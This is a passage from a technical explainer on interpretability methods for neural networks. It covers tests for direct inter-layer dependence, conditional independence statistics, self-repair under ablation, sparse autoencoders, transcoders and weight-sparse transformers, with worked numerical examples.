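The choice of z can change the answer. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if we hold the patient's aspirin at a normal dose, but not if we hold it at zero. A neuron can behave the same way. Suppose it computes ReLU(m + s − 1), where m is an activation in the previous layer, s is an activation in an earlier one, and both are 0 or 1. Changing s from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 1 if m is held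 at 1, but has no effect if m is held at 0. The inputs x therefore have to cover many different states of the previous layer.

In a residual network, the experimenter has to hold the output of the previous block fixed, not the running sum. The next block reads only the sum, so holding the sum fixed would show zero effect in any network. In a transformer, the attention blocks between the two layers also have to stay fixed, or they will pass the change on. The divisor Z, which normalises the stream, can also change a neuron's activation, so it is best to run the test once with Z held fixed and once with Z recomputed. With Z fixed, the formula that Knittel and Pfister used gives the effect on an MLP neuron's sum as the total of the changes in the contributions from layer l−2.

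In a small residual example, the first block computes f0(x) = 2x, and the second block receives A = x + f0(x) and computes f1(A) = ReLU(A − 4). Changing x from 1 to 3 raises A from 3 to 9 and f1 from 0 to 5. If we hold f0 at 2 while x changes, A is 5 and f1 is 1, so the direct effect is 1. If only f0 changes, A is 7 and f1 is 3, so the indirect effect is 3. The two effects add up to 4 instead of 5 because f1 stays at 0 until A exceeds 4, so each separate change loses the first unit of its increase in A, while the combined change loses that unit only once. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total therefore doesn't give the direct effect.

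### Path patching

The clamping test is a special case of path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced in a study of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "After John and Mary went to the park, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The study looked at attention heads, which run in parallel within an attention block and each compute separately which positions to read. To test the path from one head to another, it replaced the first head's output with the output that head produced on a different sentence, and froze all the other heads. It recorded what the second head then computed, inserted only that into a final run, and measured the change in the model's answer.

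In this procedure, the MLP blocks between the two heads respond to the change, so a "direct" path between heads may run through MLP neurons. Testing whether one MLP layer depends directly on another requires also freezing the MLP blocks in between.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write the network with a separate copy of the input for each path. If the residual example's output is f1(A) + A, this gives

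G = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

When all four copies are 1, G is 3. The clamping test changes only x2, the copy that reaches f1 without going through f0. Setting x2 to 3 raises G to 4, and setting all four copies to 3 raises it to 14. An account of the network that ignores the direct path therefore misses 1 of the total change of 11, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would say it explains 91 per cent. The Markov assumption is false here, but an explainer might accept the error for a simpler account.

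Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer that has attention blocks but no MLP blocks. Two heads in its second layer help to continue repeated phrases. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", for example, they favour "bad". The hypothesis that these heads read the word they copy straight from the embedding, bypassing the first layer, explained 64.1 per cent of their effect on the loss. When the hypothesis also allowed the first layer's heads to pass on the word, it explained 86.2 per cent. The second layer thus gets much, but not all, of what it copies directly from the embedding.

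*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that a component A may affect C only through B, or it may affect C directly while B boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching, which replaces A's activation and lets everything else respond, can't distinguish these cases, so telling them apart requires cutting individual paths.

### The prediction test

The clamping test works with exact activations, so it can't show whether the labels in an explanation are good enough. For that, the experimenter needs a prediction test:

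1. For a large sample of inputs, record the label of one neuron in layer l and all the labels in layers l−1 and l−2. Set some of the inputs aside.
2. On the rest, train a model to predict the neuron's label from the labels of layer l−1.
3. Train another model of the same kind that also receives the labels of layer l−2.
4. On the inputs set aside, calculate the average of log₂(p₂/p₁), where p₁ is the probability that the model from step 2 gave to the correct answer and p₂ is the probability from the model in step 3.

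If both models predict the true probabilities, the expected gain is the conditional mutual information I(c(l); c(l−2) | c(l−1)), where c(l) here is the one neuron's label. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar comparison to measure what a layer's activations add to a baseline, such as the identity of the word. With this method, properties like part of speech turned out to be accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

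Even useless labels produce a small gain or loss by chance. There are three common ways to judge whether a gain is real.

If there are only a few labels, the experimenter can count how often each combination occurs and estimate the conditional mutual information from the counts. The usual statistic is G = 2N·I, where N is the number of inputs and I is the estimate in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). For a single comparison between two on-or-off labels, chance produces a G above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time.

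A permutation test needs no such threshold. The experimenter groups inputs that have identical labels in layer l−1, then shuffles the earlier labels within each group. This breaks any connection between the earlier labels and the neuron's label that the labels in layer l−1 do not account for. If G for the real data is larger than 95 per cent of the values from shuffled data, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

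For continuous activations, Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose predicting both the earlier activation and the target from the previous layer. For each input i, let R_i be the product of the two prediction errors. Then

T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R),

where n is the number of inputs and sd is the standard deviation. If the previous layer accounts for the whole relationship, the two errors are uncorrelated, and T falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time.

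### Both tests on the two-wheel network

In the earlier two-wheel network, h1 = u + v counts the front and rear wheels, and h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1) is active only when both are present. If we hold h1 at 1, its value for a picture with only a front wheel, and switch the input to a picture with both wheels, h2 stays at 0. For all 16 pairs of inputs, h2 keeps its original value when h1 is held fixed, so the network passes the clamping test.

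The labels fail the prediction test. Suppose there are 100 pictures, 25 for each combination of u and v. The label F1, "wheel", is present in 75 of them. The table groups these 75 by whether they have a front wheel and whether F2, "two wheels", is present.

| | F2 absent | F2 present |
|---|---|---|
| No front wheel | 25 | 0 |
| Front wheel | 25 | 25 |

If the front wheel made no difference once we know F1, we would expect about 8 pictures in the cell that contains 0. The 0.19 bits of conditional mutual information calculated earlier equal 0.131 in natural units, so G is about 26, far above the threshold of 3.84. Even 15 pictures would reach that threshold on average. In a permutation test, only about 2 shuffles in a million would leave that cell empty.

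Shah and Peters's statistic leads to the same conclusion. When F1 is present, the best predictions are 2/3 for u and 1/3 for F2. The product of the two prediction errors is then 2/9 for a rear wheel alone, −1/9 for a front wheel alone and 2/9 for both. Both errors are zero for pictures without wheels. Over all the pictures, the product has a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.144, so T = 10 × 0.083/0.144, or about 5.8.

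### What a statistical test has to assume

The two-wheel network has only two strata, but 20 on-or-off labels in the previous layer give more than a million, and most of those will contain one input or none. The experimenter then has to use a statistical model that pools information across strata, and the result depends on whether that model is right.

With continuous activations, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters proved that if a test keeps its false alarm rate below, say, 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution, it can't detect any dependence more than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the previous layer's activation is 0.4137 and an earlier label is 1. We could record the label in the tenth decimal place of the activation, as 0.4137000001. No practical test could detect the change, but the activation would now determine the label, so the label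 would add no information. Almost any dependent data can be matched in this way by nearly identical data that are conditionally independent, so a test that rarely rejects conditional independence for the matched data must also rarely reject it for the original data.

Their own statistic avoids the problem, provided the two regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors in estimating the true averages shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, a mean squared error well below 0.01 in each regression would be enough.

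Even with good regressions, T can miss a dependence because it measures an average. If an earlier neuron raises the target in daylight pictures and lowers it by the same amount in night pictures, the two effects may cancel. Testing each group separately would reveal both. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that regression tests generally check only whether earlier information changes the target's average. This is enough for an on-or-off label, because the average determines the whole distribution, but an earlier layer could change how widely an activation varies without changing its average.

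### False alarms in the prediction test

A regression of the wrong shape can make two activations look dependent given the previous layer when they are not. Suppose the previous layer's activation z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an earlier activation and the target each equal (z − 1)² plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. Once we know z, neither helps to predict the other. But the best straight-line fit to this curve is flat, so both sets of errors still contain (z − 1)² and tend to rise and fall together. T is about 4.9 with 100 inputs and about 9.8 with 400.

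More data therefore makes this mistake worse. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) derives the same result for a widely used test based on kernels, a flexible kind of regression. If the regression errors stay the same size while the number of test inputs grows, the test will almost surely report a dependence. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) proposes two corrections learned from generated data. The more cautious one protects better against false alarms but can also hide real effects. A simpler precaution is to repeat the test with several kinds of regression and distrust a result that only the crudest of them produces.

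Near-deterministic layers cause another problem. In a plain network, the exact activations of the previous layer determine those of the next, so any prediction error comes from the regression. For example, a straight line in h1 can't reproduce the bend in ReLU(h1 − 1). The product uv equals h2 exactly, so a model that can multiply earlier labels will predict h2 better than the line does, even though h1 alone determines h2. Shah and Peters's theory excludes this case because it requires the true errors to vary. The clamping test is the better choice for exact activations.

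Labels can also predict the neuron almost perfectly. If they are correct on 99 per cent of inputs, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 errors for earlier labels to explain. If the earlier labels never vary within a stratum, the test can't detect any dependence on them.

Finally, testing many pairs produces false alarms even when each test is sound. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each give a million pairs, of which about 50,000 would exceed the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent requires raising the threshold for |T| from 1.96 to about 5.5. The two-wheel network's value of 5.8 would still exceed it. Shah and Peters instead compare the largest |T| with simulated maxima that account for the correlations between pairs. An experimenter who can tolerate a few false alarms can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported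 dependences that are false.

### Combinations that never occur

The clamping test combines layer l−1 from one input with layer l−2 from another, which may give a combination that no real input produces. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s − m), where s is an earlier neuron for wheels and m is a neuron in the previous layer that is active for any vehicle part. On real pictures m is always at least as large as s, so the neuron is always inactive. If we hold m at 0, its value on a picture of a lawn, and set s to 1, its value on a picture of a car, the neuron's activation becomes 1. The test has then found a connection that exists but never affects the network's behaviour on real pictures.

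To test whether a direct path matters in practice, the experimenter can choose x′ so that its activations in layer l−1 are close to those of x. The mixed state is then close to one that the network really produces. If a large sample contains no pairs of inputs with similar activations in layer l−1 but different activations in layer l−2, then layer l−1 practically determines layer l−2, and the direct path doesn't matter for prediction.

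### When later layers compensate

A common way to test dependence, ablating a layer and looking only at the network's final answer, can be misleading because later layers may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. It compared each layer's direct effect, measured with all other layers held at their normal outputs, to its total effect, measured after later layers had responded.

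Removing an attention layer often lowered the score of the model's answer by much less than the layer's direct contribution to that score. This was because a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The model had been trained without dropout (randomly disabling neurons during training), so dropout can't explain them.

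A small change in the final answer is therefore weak evidence that later layers don't use the ablated layer. If they compensate for its removal, they must depend on it, directly or indirectly. The clamping test avoids this problem because it holds the layer in between fixed and reads layer l before any later layer can respond.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found compensation in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. They attribute possibly 30 per cent of it to the final normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then with no other response the answer's score changes by

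(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect).

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller than the head's contribution, even though no later neuron has responded to the ablation.

The name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small contains a well-studied case. When *Interpretability in the Wild* removed the three heads that mainly copy the right name, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed:

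score(u) = effect of removing u after the main heads − effect of removing u alone.

A backup has a small effect while the main heads are intact and a large one after they are removed, so its score is high. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The list of known backups came from an experiment that also removed the main heads, which may favour the method somewhat. An experimenter can make the same comparison for layers by ablating layer l−2 once with layer l−1 intact and once with layer l−1 ablated.

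Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Rushing and Nanda thought that compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They changed the activations of one or two important neurons in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. Let λ be 1 at a neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the opposite statement and 0 halfway between. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer follows

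E(λ) = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and 1 when λ is 0. After a single ablation, this change of sign would look like a change in the component's role, but its response to the earlier neuron, γ, is the same throughout. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half steps fairly well. These results support a fixed response within the natural range of activations, but they come mostly from one kind of task. They are also a reason to vary an activation in steps, because zero and mean ablation set λ to values that the experimenter has not chosen and that differ between inputs.

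When one component compensates for the removal of another, that doesn't prove there is a direct path between them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared two interventions in Pythia-410M, a small language model. One removed a group of attention heads entirely, and the other cut only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full removal but not after the cut, so the effect of the removal must have reached them at least partly through other components.

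### Controls with known answers

Before testing a real network, an experimenter should try the whole procedure on networks where the right result is known. One such control is a planted skip connection. In the two-wheel network, we can add a direct connection from u to the second neuron:

h2 = ReLU(h1 + ½u − 1).

With h1 held at 1, changing u from 1 to 0 lowers h2 from 0.5 to 0, so the clamping test should show a change of −0.5. As *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) notes, extra units that copy the signal through the intermediate layers can always replace a skip connection. Replacing the skip connection here with a first-layer unit that copies u gives a plain network with exactly the same outputs. When both first-layer units are held, the test should show no change. If it still shows −0.5, the experimenter has forgotten to hold the copy.

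The experimenter can find how weak a connection the procedure can detect by reducing the planted weight from ½ towards zero. For the prediction test, the experimenter can also generate labels from a known rule that uses only the previous layer, and count how often the test wrongly reports a dependence on earlier layers.

Larger controls exist for transformers. *Tracr* (2023) compiles programs into transformers, so the path each piece of information takes is known in advance, but the compiled weights may be much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) contains transformers that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations similar to those of ordinary trained models. Researchers can use compiled networks to find mistakes in the code and trained ones to estimate how often the method will be wrong in practice.

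Experiments on real networks also need a control, because any large disturbance may change something. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups, so the earlier success in revealing them by removing the main heads was not just a reaction to damage. The equivalent control in a clamping test is to change layer l−2 by the same amount in random directions.

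### Reading the two results together

The table assumes that the controls worked and that the tests covered a wide range of inputs.

| Clamping effect | Label effect | Wiring | Labels | One-feature assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No sign of a direct path | The previous layer's labels are enough on these inputs | Not tested, since wrong labels can still predict one another |
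| Absent | Present | No sign of a direct path | The previous layer's labels leave out something it passes on | May be false, but a label that ignores strength gives the same result |
| Present | Absent | A direct path exists | The labels are enough anyway, because the path adds nothing that they don't predict | Not tested |
| Present | Present | A direct path exists | The labels may be poor, or the direct path may explain the whole effect | Undecided until the direct path is cut |

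The two-wheel network belongs in the second row. To find the cause of such a result, the experimenter can replace each on-or-off label with the true strength of its feature, such as the number of wheels in the picture. If earlier labels then stop helping, the labels were too coarse. If they stop helping only when the labelled neurons' exact activations are used, at least one of these neurons carries information besides its feature, and the one-feature assumption is false for it. If they still help with the exact activations, the missing information is probably in a neuron without a label.

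In the fourth row, the experimenter can cut the direct path by replacing the signal it carries from layer l−2 with that signal's average, then recompute the labels in layer l and repeat the prediction test. If earlier labels still improve the prediction, the previous layer's labels are also incomplete.

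## Explanation methods that drop one or both assumptions

If a neuron fails these tests because it has several unrelated features, no single label will fit it, and the explainer needs different units. Researchers have tried splitting neurons into parts, combining them into groups, and training a second model to find new units. Others train the network itself so that its neurons are easier to label. Most of these methods drop the assumption that each neuron has one feature, but then assume that each new unit has one. Only some also drop the assumption that each layer depends on just the previous one.

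### Splitting a neuron into parts

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, divide a neuron into several subunits, each meant to have one feature. They assume that different features activate the neuron through different inputs from the previous layer, so their method still relies on adjacent layers. It has four steps:

1. Collect the parts of images that activate the neuron most strongly.
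2. For each of them, multiply every input from the previous layer by its weight. This gives the input's contribution to the neuron's sum.
3. Scale each list of contributions to the same length and group similar lists. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups, and each group becomes a subunit.
4. Divide the neuron's weights among the subunits. If an input contributes clearly more in one or a few groups than in the rest, their subunits share its weight. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally.

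Suppose the neuron that responds to both wheels and clock faces has a weight of 2 for spokes, 1 for tyres, 2 for numerals and 1 for round outlines, and each input is 0 or 1. Its sum is 4 for a wheel and 3 for a clock. DUNE assigns spokes and tyres to one subunit and numerals to another, and splits the weight for round outlines equally between them. The first subunit then has a value of 3.5 for a wheel and 0.5 for a clock, and the second has 0.5 for a wheel and 2.5 for a clock. The values add up to 4 and 3, so the network's output doesn't change. But the first subunit still responds weakly to clocks and the second to wheels, because both features use the round outline.

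Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2, an image model, and compared it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, which the following sections explain. In the table, coherence measures how similar the images that most activate a unit are to each other. The prediction score measures how well one concept predicts a unit's activations across the whole image set, as in Oikarinen and Weng's test. Accuracy is how often the model classifies images correctly when the method's output replaces the original activations.

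| Units | Coherence | Prediction score | Accuracy | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 48% |
| Most coherent SAE tested | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90% |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 79.7% | 82% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE matches the original model's accuracy by design, so the main finding is the improvement in the first two columns. The coherence score may favour DUNE somewhat, because it measures similarity using the model's own representation, and DUNE groups images by the model's own activity. When three vision-language models judged the images instead, they ranked DUNE second, behind a method that reproduced only 57 per cent of the variation. The original units may also have been a weak baseline. The layer had 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so its units were probably outputs of an MLP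 block rather than neurons in the sense used here, and such outputs have less of a privileged basis.

The next layer still receives only the sum of each neuron's subunits. An explainer can use DUNE to determine whether a wheel or a clock activated the neuron, but the neuron's activation alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the car neuron's rule has to mention both. DUNE also treats each neuron separately, so several subunits in a layer may have the same feature.

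### Groups of neurons as units

DUNE doesn't look for features that are distributed over several neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, take patterns of activity over groups of neurons as their units. They record the activations of one MLP layer in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each word or word fragment of a text, and approximate it as

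A ≈ Z Y.

Each column of Z is a pattern over the neurons, and each column of Y lists how much of each pattern is present at one position in the text. This is the earlier formula h = Wa applied to many inputs at once, with Z in place of W and the columns of Y in place of a. The entries of Y can't be negative, so patterns can be added but not subtracted. The algorithm keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z, which limits each pattern to a small group of neurons. The method assumes that a layer's activity is a sum of these patterns, and that each pattern, rather than each neuron, corresponds to one feature.

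Shafran and colleagues found that the patterns for the days of the week share a core group of neurons, while other neurons promote or suppress particular days. In a layer with three neurons, "Monday" might have the pattern (1, 1, 0) and "Tuesday" the pattern (1, 0, 1). The first neuron is active for both days, so labelling it "Monday" would be wrong. When they applied the method again to the patterns, it combined narrow features, such as JavaScript and Python, into broader ones, such as programming.

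They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each pattern, then compared the pattern with the model's activity on new sentences. In most layers, more than three quarters of the patterns matched sentences about the described concept better than neutral sentences. The test is lenient, since a pattern unrelated to its description would pass about half the time, but SAEs did no better overall.

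The patterns did better than SAEs at steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activity to see whether the text it writes moves towards the concept. They also beat a supervised method that finds a direction from examples of the concept. However, each feature's score was the best across several strengths and both signs, so it measures the feature's effect under the most favourable setting.

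The approximation leaves an error, A − ZY. Most reported results use 100 patterns per layer, far fewer than Llama's 14,336 neurons, and later layers may use activity that these patterns miss. The method doesn't describe how the patterns in one layer produce those in the next, so it neither needs nor tests the Markov assumption.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE also describes activity as a sum of patterns, but it usually learns many more patterns than the layer has neurons and allows only a few to be active at a time. If x is the list of activations, a simple version computes

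f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f contains the activations of the learned features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i,

where the first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a sparsity penalty of this kind, while many newer SAEs simply keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. The assumption is that a few items from a large, fixed list of features account for each activation pattern. A neuron can then take part in any number of features.

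In an early demonstration, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a one-layer transformer. They broke 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*.

The number of features is partly the researcher's choice. When Bricken and colleagues increased the size of the SAE from 512 to more than 131,000 features, single features split into groups of related features. One that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three with slightly different roles. A larger SAE gives a finer list of features without showing that the coarser list was wrong, so this is the same problem as deciding whether a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one feature or two.

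The penalty on activity can also distort features. *Sparse Transformer* mentions reports of absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a layer represents "weekday" and "Monday" by two directions at right angles, and a text about Monday has a value of 1 along each. Separate features for the two would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions needs an activation of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "Monday" feature that also represents "weekday", and a "weekday" feature that is active on every weekday except Monday. The activation of that "weekday" feature depends on which weekday it is, so the feature itself violates the one-feature assumption.

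### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is rarely exact. The real activations are x = x̂ + e, where e is the error, and a neuron in the next layer with input weights w receives

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e.

The explainer has labels only for the features in x̂, but the network also uses e. Suppose a layer has two outputs, 3a and b, where a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The outputs have variances of 9 and 1, so an SAE whose only feature represents a reproduces 90 per cent of the total variance. If a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(b), its input is entirely in the error, so the labelled feature doesn't help predict the neuron's activation.

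If an earlier layer has a feature for b, adding its label to the prediction removes one bit of uncertainty about the neuron, so the Markov assumption fails for the labels. As with an unlabelled neuron, this can look like a direct connection from the earlier layer, but b passes through the layer between, in the part of that layer's activity that the SAE left out.

The share of variation an SAE reproduces therefore doesn't measure how much of the next layer's computation it explains. Losing a small share can matter a great deal, as in this example, but in the DINOv2 experiment the basic SAE lost more than half of the variation and accuracy fell by only about seven percentage points.

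### Transcoders

An SAE describes a layer's activity at one point but not how the network computed it. A transcoder instead takes the input x of an MLP block and predicts its output y:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each learned feature has input weights and output weights, like a neuron, and the explainer can read the transcoder as a larger, sparser version of the MLP block. The error is now y − ŷ, the part of the block's output that the transcoder does not predict. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a model that plays chess, transcoders and similar replacements for attention blocks explained more than 60 per cent of the variance, with errors averaging less than 30 per cent of the size of the output.

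*Sparse Transformer* compared transcoders with SAEs on a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. The layer's output is a sum of a few known patterns, so the correct features are known. Both methods were given the right number of features and the right value of K. Each neuron was then matched to the learned feature whose output weights pointed in the most similar direction, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder probably did better because it had to reproduce a computation, not just a list of numbers. But even under these ideal conditions, its features only approximated the neurons that performed the computation.

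Transcoders also make it easy to trace connections between distant layers. Ignoring normalisation and the attention blocks, the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

activation of s × (output weights of s · input weights of t).

Knittel and Pfister's formula for neurons has the same structure and applies to any two layers. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) uses these connections to label features without relying on the Markov assumption. The method goes through the layers from first to last and gives each feature the labels of the features in all earlier layers that have unusually strong connections to it. It then tests each word in those labels and keeps only the words that activate the feature. This works for features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

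For other features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues look at which earlier features and attention heads contribute to each activation. They found that a learned feature can still mix several concepts, so they group its inputs by these contributions and describe each group separately. DUNE groups a neuron's inputs similarly, but uses only contributions from the previous layer.

### Writing to all later layers

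Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features receives input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the MLP output of layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), with the sum taken over layers k from 1 to l,

where a(k) lists the feature activations in layer k and W_dec(k→l) contains their output weights for layer l. The output of layer 10 is thus a sum over the features of ten layers, and the previous layer has no special role. Training minimises the squared errors of all these predictions plus a sparsity penalty. For a model with 17 MLP blocks, there are 17 × 18/2 = 153 tables of output weights, while separate transcoders would need 17.

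Ameisen and colleagues chose the cross-layer transcoder because it shortens explanations. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", separate transcoders produced a chain in which seven features for Copenhagen activated one another in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. On this kind of prompt, its paths from input to answer averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

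To measure how well the features reproduce a whole model, they replaced all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's predictions. The largest version, with 10 million features, predicted the same next word as the original model on about half of the prompts. They excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for transcoders in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of prompts.

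Writing to later layers may not always help. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders matched the original model more often than separate transcoders for each layer did. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types performed about equally well in an image model. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, and did worse when they replaced every layer for the whole image.

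Agreement on half of the prompts is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues add corrections for each prompt. They calculate the transcoder's error at every layer, add it back, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces every activation on that prompt exactly, and they draw a graph of how its features influence one another.

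The graph shows each correction as an error node, which influences later features but has no incoming connections. In the real network, the error depends on earlier layers, so the graph cannot trace information that passes through it back to its source. On one prompt, which hid a request for malware behind scrambled capital letters and misspellings, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

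A cross-layer transcoder can also predict the right outputs but compute them differently from the original network. Suppose the first MLP block writes 3x to the residual stream, and the second writes half of what the first wrote. When x is 1, they write 3 and 1.5. A single feature in the first layer of the transcoder can write both numbers, and the outputs match for every positive x. But if someone removes the first block's output, the second block of the original network writes 0. The transcoder still writes 1.5, because it has replaced the dependence between adjacent layers with a direct path that the network doesn't have.

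*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. Two mechanisms can always produce the same output, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they also tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. Across pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted and actual influence was 0.72. The effects of a change matched the predictions fairly well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable as hypotheses about short steps than as accounts of a long chain.

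### Training with sparse weights

The methods above describe networks that are already trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new networks so that more neurons would have one feature each. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could use only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

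They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At the same loss, the circuits for these tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models. The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second neuron to copy its type.

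This circuit violates the Markov assumption if "the previous layer" means the previous block, because layer 10 directly uses what a much earlier layer wrote. But sparse weights make such long connections easier to explain. Unlike an ordinary transformer's residual stream, this one has a privileged basis, because rotating its coordinates would make most of the zero weights non-zero. Gao and colleagues found that some coordinates correspond to recognisable concepts, so an explainer could label those and treat the whole stream as the previous layer.

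Sparse weights also prevent the common mistake of assuming that strongly connected features are related. In a dense network, two unrelated features can have a strong connection just because they share coordinates of the stream, even if they never occur together. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that training with sparse weights rules out these connections, called interference weights.

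The models only partly satisfy the one-feature assumption. Some neurons in the circuits had the same meaning on all the training data, but others did not, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes. Labels that only record whether a feature is present would also miss part of the computation. In one circuit, for example, the strength of a single coordinate represents how deeply a list is nested. The model computes this strength as an average over the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute it. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability.

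Olah argued that each weight can be understood on its own where neurons correspond to features. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by removing one weight at a time and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25 per cent. The table shows how many non-zero weights reliably passed on new text.

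| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but most of the remaining weights still have no short rule. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the model's real computations. Gao and colleagues had warned that mean ablation, which they used to test the circuits, is an imperfect measure.

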